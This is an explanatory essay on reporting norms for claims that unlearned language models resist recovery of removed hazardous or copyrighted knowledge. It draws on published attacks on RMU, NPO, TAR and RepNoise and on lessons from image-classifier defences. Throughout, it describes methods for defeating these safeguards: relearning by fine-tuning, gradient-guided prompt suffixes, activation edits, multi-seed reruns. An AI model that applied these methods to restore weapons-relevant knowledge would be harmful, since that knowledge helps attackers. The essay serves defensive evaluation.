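# Reporting norms for claims that an unlearned language model resists recovery of removed knowledge

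## What a robustness claim about an unlearned model says

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a machine-learning model after training. In a large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, an engineer cannot look up a fact and delete it because the knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights. The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted documents, but this costs far too much at that scale, as Lizzo and Heck note in *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). Developers instead train the finished model a little further, in a way meant to make it lose the chosen knowledge. The model before this further training is called the original model, and the result is called the unlearned model.

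There are two main reasons to want unlearning. The older one is privacy and copyright, since a person may have a legal right to the deletion of their data, and publishers object when a model reproduces their books. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), researchers first proposed unlearning for those purposes and later turned to hazardous knowledge, meaning whatever in a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Somebody may want hazardous knowledge back and be willing to work for it, so papers on unlearning often claim that a method removed the knowledge and also make a robustness claim, which is that nobody can easily restore it.

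Nearly every method works from two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants gone, and the retain set holds data on which the model should perform as well as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the shared objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

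where θ stands for the weights, D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets, and λ for how heavily the developer weighs keeping against forgetting. The forget term ℓ_f falls as the model does worse, in some chosen sense, on the forget set. Methods differ mostly in what they choose there, and the choice matters, because a model can do worse on a text without having lost what the text taught it.

### What a low score leaves open

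The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which are close to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. One version has 4,157 questions, and the version later papers use has 3,668. The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would refuse the question in writing gets a score. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

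Li and colleagues also built an unlearning method, first called CUT and later revised as RMU. It distorts the model's activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer as the model reads) on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on Wikipedia text. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, it reduced biology accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0.

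The model no longer picks the right multiple-choice answers but remains generally capable, which is a real result. But the training changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers, and the score doesn't show whether the knowledge has left the network or whether those layers now scramble it before it reaches the output. Li and colleagues acknowledged that multiple-choice accuracy "fails to assess whether knowledge has been fully removed".

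Fan and colleagues call a low multiple-choice score necessary but not sufficient, and they add a third possibility, that the model has broken. On Qwen2.5-14B, two unlearning methods brought WMDP accuracy down to similar levels, 32 percent with RMU and 36 percent with NPO, which trains the model to avoid answers from the forget set. But the RMU model still solved 90 percent of the school-level maths problems in a standard test, while the NPO model solved none, a difference that isn't visible in the WMDP scores.

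### Three ways to look for what remains

The mildest test changes the prompt but not the model. The tester asks in another language, adds context, or runs an automated search for text that makes the model answer.

A more intrusive test uses the model's activations as it runs. The tester may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from them, or may alter them, for instance by cancelling the pattern that unlearning introduced.

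The third test is fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge is called a relearning attack. The speed of recovery matters because a model that regains a whole subject from a handful of examples probably never lost it.

These groups are not exhaustive. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, adds attacks that use the model's probabilities to infer whether a given item was in the training data. These attacks mainly concern privacy.

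*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of all three tests. It examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 whose developers had trained it to forget the Harry Potter novels and measured a 77 percent drop in its familiarity with them. Lynch and colleagues found that the drop held up fairly well when they measured it the developers' way, even in Spanish and Russian, but mostly vanished when they asked trivia questions instead. Probes recovered the answers to easy questions from the unlearned model as accurately as from the original, and fine-tuning on about a tenth of the books' text brought familiarity close to its original level. Only one of the seventeen earlier papers they surveyed had tested fine-tuning.

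Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest side-by-side comparison for hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU and with NPO. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4 percent on WMDP biology in their tests.

| WMDP biology accuracy (percent) | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, no attack | 29.9 | 29.5 |
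| Changed prompt (an optimised prefix) | 53.9 | 46.0 |
| Changed activations (one direction per layer cancelled) | 64.7 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 |

Scores like these are easier to compare as recovery, the share of the lost performance that an attack restores:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

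For RMU, recovery is about 70 percent with the changed prompt, 94 percent with fine-tuning, and slightly more than 100 percent with the changed activations. For NPO, recovery is about half under all three attacks, but NPO did not permanently erase the rest of the knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from the retain set, which by construction excludes the forget data, every method they tested lost its effect entirely.

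### Why a failed attack proves little

As that reversal illustrates, a robustness claim covers every attack of some kind, including untried ones, so one successful attack refutes it. A failed attack shows only that the attack did not work with those settings on that model.

In symbols, let A be the set of attacks that the claim covers and T the smaller set that someone has run. What matters for safety is the largest recovery any attack in A can reach, and what a paper reports is the largest recovery within T:

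$$\max_{a \in T} R(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} R(a)$$

Measured recovery is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, so measured robustness is an upper bound on the model's actual robustness. More testing can lower that upper bound but never raise it.

Li and colleagues tried GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model comply, on one biology and one cybersecurity question. To check that the attack worked, they ran it on the original model, which has 34 billion weights and refused to answer the questions. GCG succeeded in under 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing, which they called a signal of resilience. Łucki and colleagues then adapted GCG to the way RMU works, so that the search aimed to stop the model from recognising a hazardous topic, and got the 53.9 percent in the table. The two experiments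 do not match exactly, because Łucki and colleagues attacked a smaller model and measured accuracy over the whole question set, but GCG did work against RMU after a few changes.

Results from a whole family of attacks can mislead in the same way. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran eleven attacks against eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model that scored 70 percent on WMDP biology before unlearning. The best of the five prompt attacks raised the unlearned models' scores to between 27 and 39 percent, which looks like decent protection. The best attack on activations or weights raised seven of the eight to between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth reached only 36 percent, but that model had trouble producing fluent text.

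Some failed attempts to recover removed knowledge are not evidence of robustness, because the training settings do not work as an attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the optimiser, the rule that turns training examples into weight changes, and found that three of five choices did not amount to an attack. With one of the three, no model recovered anything, and with another, every model lost its general abilities.

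A successful attack counts against a robustness claim only if it falls within the claim's scope and does not itself teach the model the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues had in mind a model behind an online service, whose users have no access to the weights. Recovering the knowledge by fine-tuning the weights does not contradict a claim of that scope, though it is strong evidence about whether the knowledge is gone. Training on plenty of forget-set text might supply the knowledge, so Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the removed subject.

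Failed attacks still provide some evidence of robustness. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks generally did better than the best prompt attacks on the same model, so if a model withstands serious fine-tuning, that is some evidence that it would also withstand prompts nobody has thought of yet. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the testers tried, which readers can judge only from what the testers report.

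### One claim, and what it leaves open

Take a short claim: "our unlearned model resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning". The figure goes back to TAR, a defence by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, whose current text claims hundreds of steps. A step is one update of the weights, and 5,000 of them sounds like a lot. A reader who wants to know what it means has to ask:

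- Fine-tuning on what? In the Qwen tests of Fan and colleagues, the RMU model stayed between 32 and 36 percent on WMDP after training on unrelated tasks and rose to 79 percent after training on forget-set text.
- With what learning rate, batch size and optimiser? Five thousand tiny updates may do less than fifty large ones, and the wrong optimiser does nothing.
- How many different attacks did the developers run, and had they already used the same ones to build or choose the defence?
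- What counts as resisting? The score might have stayed at 25 percent or crept up to 40, and it might have done so because the model can no longer write a sentence.
- How would the original model have fared under the same training, or a never-trained reference, a comparable model whose training data never contained the subject? If the reference also learns nothing in 5,000 steps, the training was too feeble to test anything.
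- What happens after 50 steps, or 50,000? *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is candid on this point. It gives results for one fixed budget, warns that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claims only a ranking of methods.
- What about an attacker who does no fine-tuning? *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own machines can change prompts or activations at much lower cost, so that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.
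- Has anybody else been able to try?

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) pressed for rigorous testing of claims like this one. Five reporting norms would answer most of the list:

1. State the threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, as Tamirisa and colleagues do when they assume someone who holds the weights, fine-tunes for something like 500 steps and uses no trick prompts.
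2. Report recovery as a curve over attacker budget, as *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) does at seven budgets from 1 to 100, so that readers can see where a defence gives way.
3. Keep the attacks behind the headline result out of the design, tuning and selection of the defence.
4. Run the same attacks on the original model and, where one exists, on a never-trained reference, to separate a strong defence from a weak attack and recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.
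5. Release the weights, so that people with no stake in the defence can attack it, as Łucki and colleagues did with the public copy of the RMU model.

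## Stating the threat model: what research on image classifiers taught

The demand for a stated threat model comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "stop sign". For more than a decade, researchers have claimed that new classifiers resist attack, and other researchers have usually proved them wrong. This record is a close precedent for unlearning research, where the claim is also that no attack of a certain kind will succeed, but it is not evidence about language models.

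### Defences that failed on their own terms

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. To make one, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to increase the classifier's error fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. The attacker repeats this, sometimes thousands of times. A typical rule limits each pixel's change to 8 levels out of 256, so people see no difference.

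Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, so the usual search could no longer find the misleading images, although they still existed.

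Some of these defences cleaned each picture before classifying it, using an operation that has no usable gradient. A cleaned picture is nearly identical to the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but left it out when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. With this and two other techniques, they got past six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to zero on four of them. They kept every attack within the limits set by the defence's designers, because breaking a defence outside those limits is often easy and would not have disproved the designers' claims.

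One defence, adversarial training, did hold up. It trains a classifier on attacked pictures until the classifier labels them correctly. A classifier trained this way still labelled 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not refute the claim made for this defence.

Designers responded by testing more defences against adaptive attacks (attacks built with knowledge of the defence). The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, using well-known tools. Designers had often rerun an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers, all but one team acknowledged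 that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The failure of all thirteen defences does not give a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea. But they settled the list before attacking and reported every result, so they did not pick out only the failures. They also don't claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless, only that the designers' tests did not support the reported accuracy.

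The cycle of proposed and broken defences has not ended. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded ten detection methods, and reports that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### The checklist, translated

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned these failures into a checklist. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations it would have caught. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

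Their checklist puts a precise threat model near the top. Without one, they write, claims are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the designer doesn't say which attacker the defence is meant to stop, either any attack refutes the claim or none does.

Several other items carry over to unlearning with little change:

- **Assume that the attacker knows the defence.** Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The choice of which layers to alter during unlearning fails both conditions once the weights are public, because an attacker can try every layer and the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.
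- **Report performance without any attack.** For unlearning, this is the general ability that remains, for instance on MMLU.
- **Use attacks that really differ.** Ten fine-tuning runs at ten learning rates are one attack, tuned ten ways. A prompt search is a different attack.
- **Check that more access helps.** In image work, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, the defence is probably hiding its gradients. Someone who holds a language model's weights can also type prompts, so if prompts recover more than fine-tuning does, the fine-tuning attack probably needs work.
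- **Report every setting**, including how the testers chose it.
- **Carry forward the broken figure.** If a defence claimed 99 percent and a later attack reduced that to 80, the next paper should compare itself with 80. A new unlearning method that lists RMU among its rivals should therefore use RMU's accuracy after the attacks of Łucki and colleagues.

The checklist also has counterparts to the remaining four norms. It advises designers to extend the curve until the attack succeeds, test with attacks not used in training, attack a similar undefended model and release the trained model.

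Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image separately and counting it as broken if any attack breaks it. This makes sense for images because the attacker wants a wrong label and can see when one appears. On a four-option test like WMDP, though, the attacker wants the right answer and doesn't know which it is. Five attacks that guess independently at random would hit the right answer at least once on 76 percent of questions (1 − 0.75⁵), so a tester who scored question by question would report a large recovery that no attacker could use. For multiple-choice tests, it is safer to report the accuracy of the best single attack over the whole test.

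### Why the budget needs declaring

The bigger difference concerns how far an attacker may go. For images, the rule is that the altered picture x′ must stay close to the original x:

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here 𝒟 measures the difference between the two pictures, and ε is the limit on that difference. A small limit is justified because a small change does not alter what the picture shows. The limit also has a natural maximum of half the brightness range. An attacker who can move every pixel that far can destroy any photograph by turning it plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

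Carlini and colleagues left changes to the network's weights out of scope altogether and gave them as an example of what an unconstrained attacker might do. For an unlearned model whose weights are public, changing the weights is the main attack. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta;\, D_f')$$

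where θ_u stands for the unlearned weights, δ for the change that the attacker makes and D_f′ for the part of the forget set that the attacker holds. The attacker picks whatever δ makes the model best at that text, and the formula puts no limit on δ.

Limiting the size of δ would not help much, since attackers have no reason to respect the limit. The counterpart of the grey picture is teaching the model the subject afresh, and nothing in the weights shows where recovering the removed knowledge ends and learning it anew begins. So the designer has to declare a budget for the attacker, above all how much text the attacker has and what kind.

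Carlini and colleagues also mention malware detection, where changes need not be small. An attacker can alter a malicious program as much as they like to get it past a virus scanner, provided that it still does its damage. Similarly, an attacker who restores a model's knowledge of virology needs the model to still be able to explain it.

A comparison by Yan and colleagues on the MUSE-Books benchmark shows why this matters. The benchmark's forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and its retain set comes from a fan wiki. After unlearning with a rival method, SAM+NPO, the model scored 32.8 on questions about the retained material. After 50 steps of relearning, it answered none of the questions about the novels, but its retained score had fallen to 8.7 because the attack had temporarily broken the model. After 100 steps, the retained score was 60.7 and the score on the novels was 35.4, compared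 with 45.9 before unlearning. Someone who tested only at 50 steps and looked only at the forget score would have called the model robust.

### The parts of a full statement

The burglary rating of a safe is a good example of a bounded claim. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if expert testers with common hand and power tools can't get in within 15 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open, but a buyer can learn from it who tried, with what tools and for how long, and can compare that time with how long the police take to answer the alarm.

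For an unlearned model, a statement of the same type has six parts:

1. **Goal.** What does the attacker want, and which score counts as getting it? Reciting a passage, answering exam questions and working out whether a document was in the training data are different goals.
2. **Knowledge of the defence.** The default is that the attacker has read the paper.
3. **Access.** Can the attacker only send prompts, or also read activations or change weights? Does the attacker have the original model? If the original is public, nobody needs to attack the unlearned version, and the experiment stands in for a case where the developer keeps the original private.
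4. **Data.** How many passages from the forget set does the attacker hold, and what other text? Public text on neighbouring subjects is hard to rule out.
5. **Resources.** These include training steps, computing power, money, skill and the number of attempts.
6. **General ability.** How much must the attacked model keep for the attack to count as a success?

With invented numbers, a complete claim might read: "The attacker has the unlearned weights and knows the method, but lacks the original model. With 400 forget-set passages, one graphics processor for a week and 50 attempts, the attacker can't raise WMDP biology accuracy above 35 percent without losing more than five points on MMLU." This is clumsy to read, but specific enough that another team could try to refute it right away.

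### Two published statements

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues come closer than most to fully stating the threat model for their method, PRISM. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) has no separate statement of its threat model, so readers have to piece it together from the experiments and limitations.

| Part | Yan and colleagues | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Draw out forgotten content by prompting, or restore it by fine-tuning | Draw out forgotten content, or detect what was in the training data |
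| Knowledge | The general architecture; the defence itself goes unmentioned | Not stated |
| Access | Text replies only, or the unlearned weights; never the original model | "Black-box", meaning queries only; relearning treated separately |
| Data | At most 400 forget-set samples and no retain set | For relearning, the forget set |
| Resources | One graphics processor and at most 150 relearning steps | No overall limit; settings given attack by attack |
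| General ability | Measured after each attack, with no minimum | No minimum |

Yan and colleagues declare their budget in numbers, so anyone can check their defence against it. On a set of BBC news articles, the original model's continuations had an overlap score of 58.3 with the real text. Unlearning with PRISM cut this to zero, but 150 steps of relearning brought it back to 57.3, a recovery of 98 percent. On the novels, the defence did much better against recitation, which reached only 6.8 after 100 steps, compared with 99.7 originally. The score on questions about the plot, however, rose from 0 to 33.0, a recovery of 72 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that PRISM is robust to relearning. The comparison with other methods on the novels gives this some support, but the news result contradicts it within the budget they declared.

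Some of their limits are also more believable than others. An attacker might really have no more than 400 samples, but anyone with a graphics processor can run more than 150 steps by leaving it on overnight. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about images, where they could think of few reasonable threat models that allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. The assumption that the attacker has no retain set is even less believable. The retain set for the novels comes from a public fan wiki, and Łucki and colleagues undid every method they tested by fine-tuning on retain-set text.

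Yan and colleagues call their limits conservative but realistic, and argue that a method that fails under them is unlikely to survive a stronger attacker. They are right, but a method that passes may still fail against a stronger attacker. They also ran relearning attacks only on the novels and the news articles, and only prompt attacks on hazardous biology, so their results under the 150-step budget don't show whether a method resists relearning of hazardous biology.

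Toufikuzzaman and colleagues assume a model behind an online service, and report that BLADE is resilient to four types of attack on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Two fixed trick prompts succeeded on 2 to 3 percent of the forgotten questions against BLADE, and on about half against the weakest rival method. An automated search for a suffix that unlocks the answer succeeded on at most 2 of the 25 questions they tried. They call all four types black-box, but this is wrong for the suffix search, which follows gradients and therefore needs the weights. If anything, this makes the suffix result more impressive, because the attack had more access than they stated.

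Their third test measures whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data, and the missing definition of the goal is a serious problem here. The measure compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the text, and zero means that the two look alike. BLADE scored between 50 and 88, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count any positive value as no leakage. Yan and colleagues, using a measure of the same name, want a value between −5 and 5. They count a score of 83 on the news articles against their own method, because they reason that a model that predicts a text unnaturally badly also leaks information. By their standard, BLADE fails the test that its designers say it passes.

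Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE is vulnerable to relearning. One pass over the forget set, which holds between 40 and 400 questions and answers, cut its overall score by 69 percent on average, in a single run per setting. That score combines forgetting with general ability, so the drop doesn't measure how much removed knowledge came back. They list the weakness among their limitations and describe the attacker as strictly stronger than the one they defend against. This is how a paper should state the limits of its claim, but readers would find the limitation more easily if it stood beside the claim. The abstract doesn't mention it and uses "robustness" mostly to mean stable training.

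### Does a narrow statement make the claim too easy?

A designer who chooses the limits on the attacker can choose limits that the defence already withstands. For example, resistance to ten steps of fine-tuning on five examples is easy to achieve and worthless, but a paper could state that threat model perfectly and still have "robust" in its title.

Image researchers had this problem too. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual limit on pixel changes is highly artificial and does not match real threats. Even so, claims of robustness within such limits were hard to satisfy. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues broke defences without exceeding the limits that the designers had chosen, and a defence that fails a narrow test will almost certainly fail a wider one. Success on a narrow test is less informative, since adversarial training held up within its limits but offers only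 limited protection against other types of change to the picture.

Stating a narrow threat model also helps critics. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack outside the stated limits does not refute the claim, but it is useful research because it can show that the defence has little practical value. When the limits are unstated, the designer can answer any successful attack by saying that the defence was never meant to stop that attacker.

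Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defence. They also hold that a threat model must not constrain the approach an attacker takes, though it may limit what the attacker has to work with. The threat model of Tamirisa and colleagues breaks this second rule by excluding trick prompts.

Under this rule, the comparison with safes fails for a model whose weights are public. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm is ringing and someone is coming. Nobody is coming to stop a person who has downloaded a model, so a limit on time or training steps protects very little, and the limits that might still constrain them are on data, money and skill. The operator of an online service can watch the queries and close the account, so a cap on the number of attempts is reasonable to declare for such a service.

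## What other teams found when they repeated published tests

The record on image classifiers exists because people repeatedly reran each other's tests. In 2024, several teams began doing the same for unlearned language models. Each rerun is a case study in which a second team repeats the designers' evaluation, or something close to it, on one or two published models and checks whether the result holds up.

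### A score that suited the method

The "Who's Harry Potter" model is an early case. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made it by fine-tuning Llama 2 on passages that replaced the novels' distinctive names and terms with generic wording. They measured the effect by having GPT-4 grade the model's continuations of Harry Potter text, and called the score Familiarity.

Lynch and colleagues suspected that this score overstated how well the method worked. A model gets a high Familiarity score by writing terms specific to Harry Potter, a habit the training suppressed. So they turned to trivia questions, which a model can answer without writing in the style of the books. The unlearned model did better than the original on the short-answer questions.

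The training still lowered Familiarity further than a prompt did when Lynch and colleagues told the original model to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. But it also did damage that the developers, Eldan and Russinovich, had missed. They had tested general knowledge and found little harm, but Lynch and colleagues tested subjects close to the novels and found clear losses on English mythology and on the production of the Harry Potter films.

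A paper should therefore report at least one forgetting score in a format that the training did not target, and at least one score on similar subjects that the model was supposed to keep. Lynch and colleagues surveyed seventeen earlier papers and found that only one had measured side effects on similar subjects, and none had tested forgetting in another language or with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's training).

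Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hazardous knowledge later in 2024, when fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set undid every unlearning method they tested. Their result suggests that a paper claiming knowledge is gone should also report how much of it returns after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the subject, because such text can't have taught the model that knowledge.

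Li and colleagues never meant RMU to survive changes to the weights, though. The designers of two other defences did aim for that.

### Two defences built to survive fine-tuning

RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, protects a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It trains the model to produce activations close to random noise in every layer for harmful questions and answers, while preserving its performance on ordinary text. The researchers described this as removing the harmful information. They reported that the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high enough learning rate (the size of each training update) breaks the defence.

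TAR, the defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, is closer to unlearning proper because it targets knowledge of weapons. It starts with an ordinary unlearning step, which pushes the activations on forget-set text towards random vectors. Then comes the unusual part. In each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would end in failure. The objective is

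$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);\, D_f)\big] + \lambda_r\, \ell_r(\theta;\, D_r)$$

where 𝒜_train is the collection of simulated attacks and a(θ) stands for the weights after attack a. The term ℓ_TR is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions about forget-set text evenly over all possible next words, so that it knows nothing useful. The last term protects the retain set as usual. An exact solution would require differentiating through 64 steps of training, which is hardly feasible for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift, a(θ) = θ + δ, and apply the gradient measured at the shifted weights directly to the original ones.

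On an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, TAR cut WMDP biology accuracy from 70.5 to 24.0 percent. Across 28 fine-tuning attacks, accuracy afterward averaged 31.3 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for RMU. The attacks ran for 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some cases, which is the source of the "5,000 steps" claim. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed that two of the 28 attacks succeeded. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

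Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and eight colleagues at Princeton and Google re-tested both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). One of the eight was Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image defences. The researchers attacked the weights the designers had released, stayed mostly within the designers' threat models, and checked with both design teams that their reimplementations were correct. For TAR, they reported results on the newer of two released versions by default, at the designers' request.

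### The same attack, run five times

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the order of the training examples, and a different order produces different final weights.

The RepNoise evaluation had no randomness, since its code never shuffled the examples and always took the model's most probable next word. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with shuffling off. They also ran each attack five times with shuffling on and nothing else changed. The most successful of the five runs left the model about as harmful as the same Llama 2 model with no defence, at two of the three learning rates that RepNoise's designers had used.

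They then reran three of the attacks that TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had used to test it, again with five seeds each. The designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP biology accuracy to about 45 percent. All three published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they had not been misreported. But the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent. Accuracy was about 28 percent before the attacks and 71 percent in the original model, so each best run recovered at least about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

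Some arithmetic shows why a single run misleads. If an attack works with probability p each time, someone who runs it n times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose each run of an attack independently succeeds with probability p = 0.3. A designer who tries the attack once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A few failures are also weak evidence that p is low. If all n runs fail, the result is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any p up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 63 percent for three runs and 45 percent for five, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring it below 5 percent.

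Few teams will fine-tune a model 59 times per attack, and they don't have to if they report how many runs they did, the attacker's best result and the spread across runs. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case over several seeds, since a defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses.

Reporting the best of several attack runs is fair, because the attacker can usually spot a good run from its falling training loss or by asking the model a few questions with known answers. But counting a multiple-choice question as correct if any of the attacks gets it right inflates recovery, because the attacker doesn't know which answers are right. Luck can't explain the gap either. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and picking the best of five runs would not raise it from 25 percent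 to 60.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the cause to their software. A standard component for training on several processors had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks presented examples only in orders already used to train the defence. After correcting this, they confirmed that TAR's resistance varies from seed to seed at 1,000 steps, but found it consistent up to 500. They now average over three seeds per attack and claim resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues ran all their TAR attacks for 1,000 steps, so their accuracy figures do not directly test this narrower claim.

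The bug would be easy to repeat, and reporting "three seeds" would not have revealed it. Designers should also check that changing the seed changes the order of the examples.

### Training software and settings

The designers of RepNoise and TAR had written their own training programs for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used program from Hugging Face, keeping the model, the data and the main settings the same. Against RepNoise, the standard program brought harmful answers back to the level of the undefended model, and did so more reliably than the designers' code. Against TAR, the attacks became more consistent and generally more successful.

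One plausible reason, which they did not test separately, is that the RepNoise code trained the model to predict padding, the filler that training software adds to short examples to make them the same length as longer ones. Training software normally ignores this filler. Learning to predict it doesn't help an attacker, so part of each update was wasted, and the attack was probably weaker than expected for its number of examples.

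Another fault in the same code was that about 75 percent of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and the attack. Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap, and RepNoise still made no significant difference.

Papers should therefore name the attack software and use a program that many people have already debugged. Designers who write their own attack to test their defence have an unintended conflict of interest, because a bug in the attack makes the defence look better and nobody has a reason to look for it.

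Attack settings affected results as much as software did. Qi and colleagues took one of the attacks TAR's designers had used on it and changed only the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the updates varies during training. The published version gave scattered results and sometimes failed, while the changed version consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy with practically the same amount of computing.

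Qi and colleagues accept that no designer can try every setting. They advise either searching widely within the stated threat model or narrowing the claim to what the tests covered. A claim about "fine-tuning" in general requires tests across learning rates, schedules, datasets, numbers of steps and parameter-efficient methods.

Averages can hide a weakness even when the tests have found it. Of the 28 attacks behind TAR's average on biology, 20 apply the same kind of fine-tuning to the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two are parameter-efficient, and those are the ones that work. Imagine a defence that two attacks undo completely, taking accuracy to 70 percent, while the other 26 leave it at 25. Its average is

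$$\frac{26 \times 25 + 2 \times 70}{28} \approx 28 \text{ percent}$$

which looks like near-perfect protection. An attacker would use one of the two that work. The designer could also lower the average further just by adding more variants of attacks that fail.

So a report should lead with the strongest attack's result and give the average second. An average suits a different claim, that ordinary users who fine-tune the model for their own purposes won't remove the safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues think this protection is worth having, provided the designer says that this is what the defence offers.

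### Where TAR's resistance came from

TAR still stopped some attacks. To find out how, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text the attacker wants it to learn. In the attacks that did poorly, the loss rose sharply during the first few updates. The gradients were very large then, and the team suspected that the resulting updates were so large that they damaged the model.

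If the defence worked mainly through this early disruption, an attack that trained stably through the first steps should get past it. They built such an attack. The loss fell smoothly to almost zero, and biology accuracy recovered in repeated runs. They conclude that TAR may work mainly by making the attacker's first updates unstable.

Tamirisa and colleagues had guarded against something very similar while developing TAR. They rejected a simpler version of the loss ℓ_TR because the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for a few steps, after which it dropped. With the final version, the loss stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In one test attack, it never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps, and they took this long plateau as a sign that the training had worked as intended.

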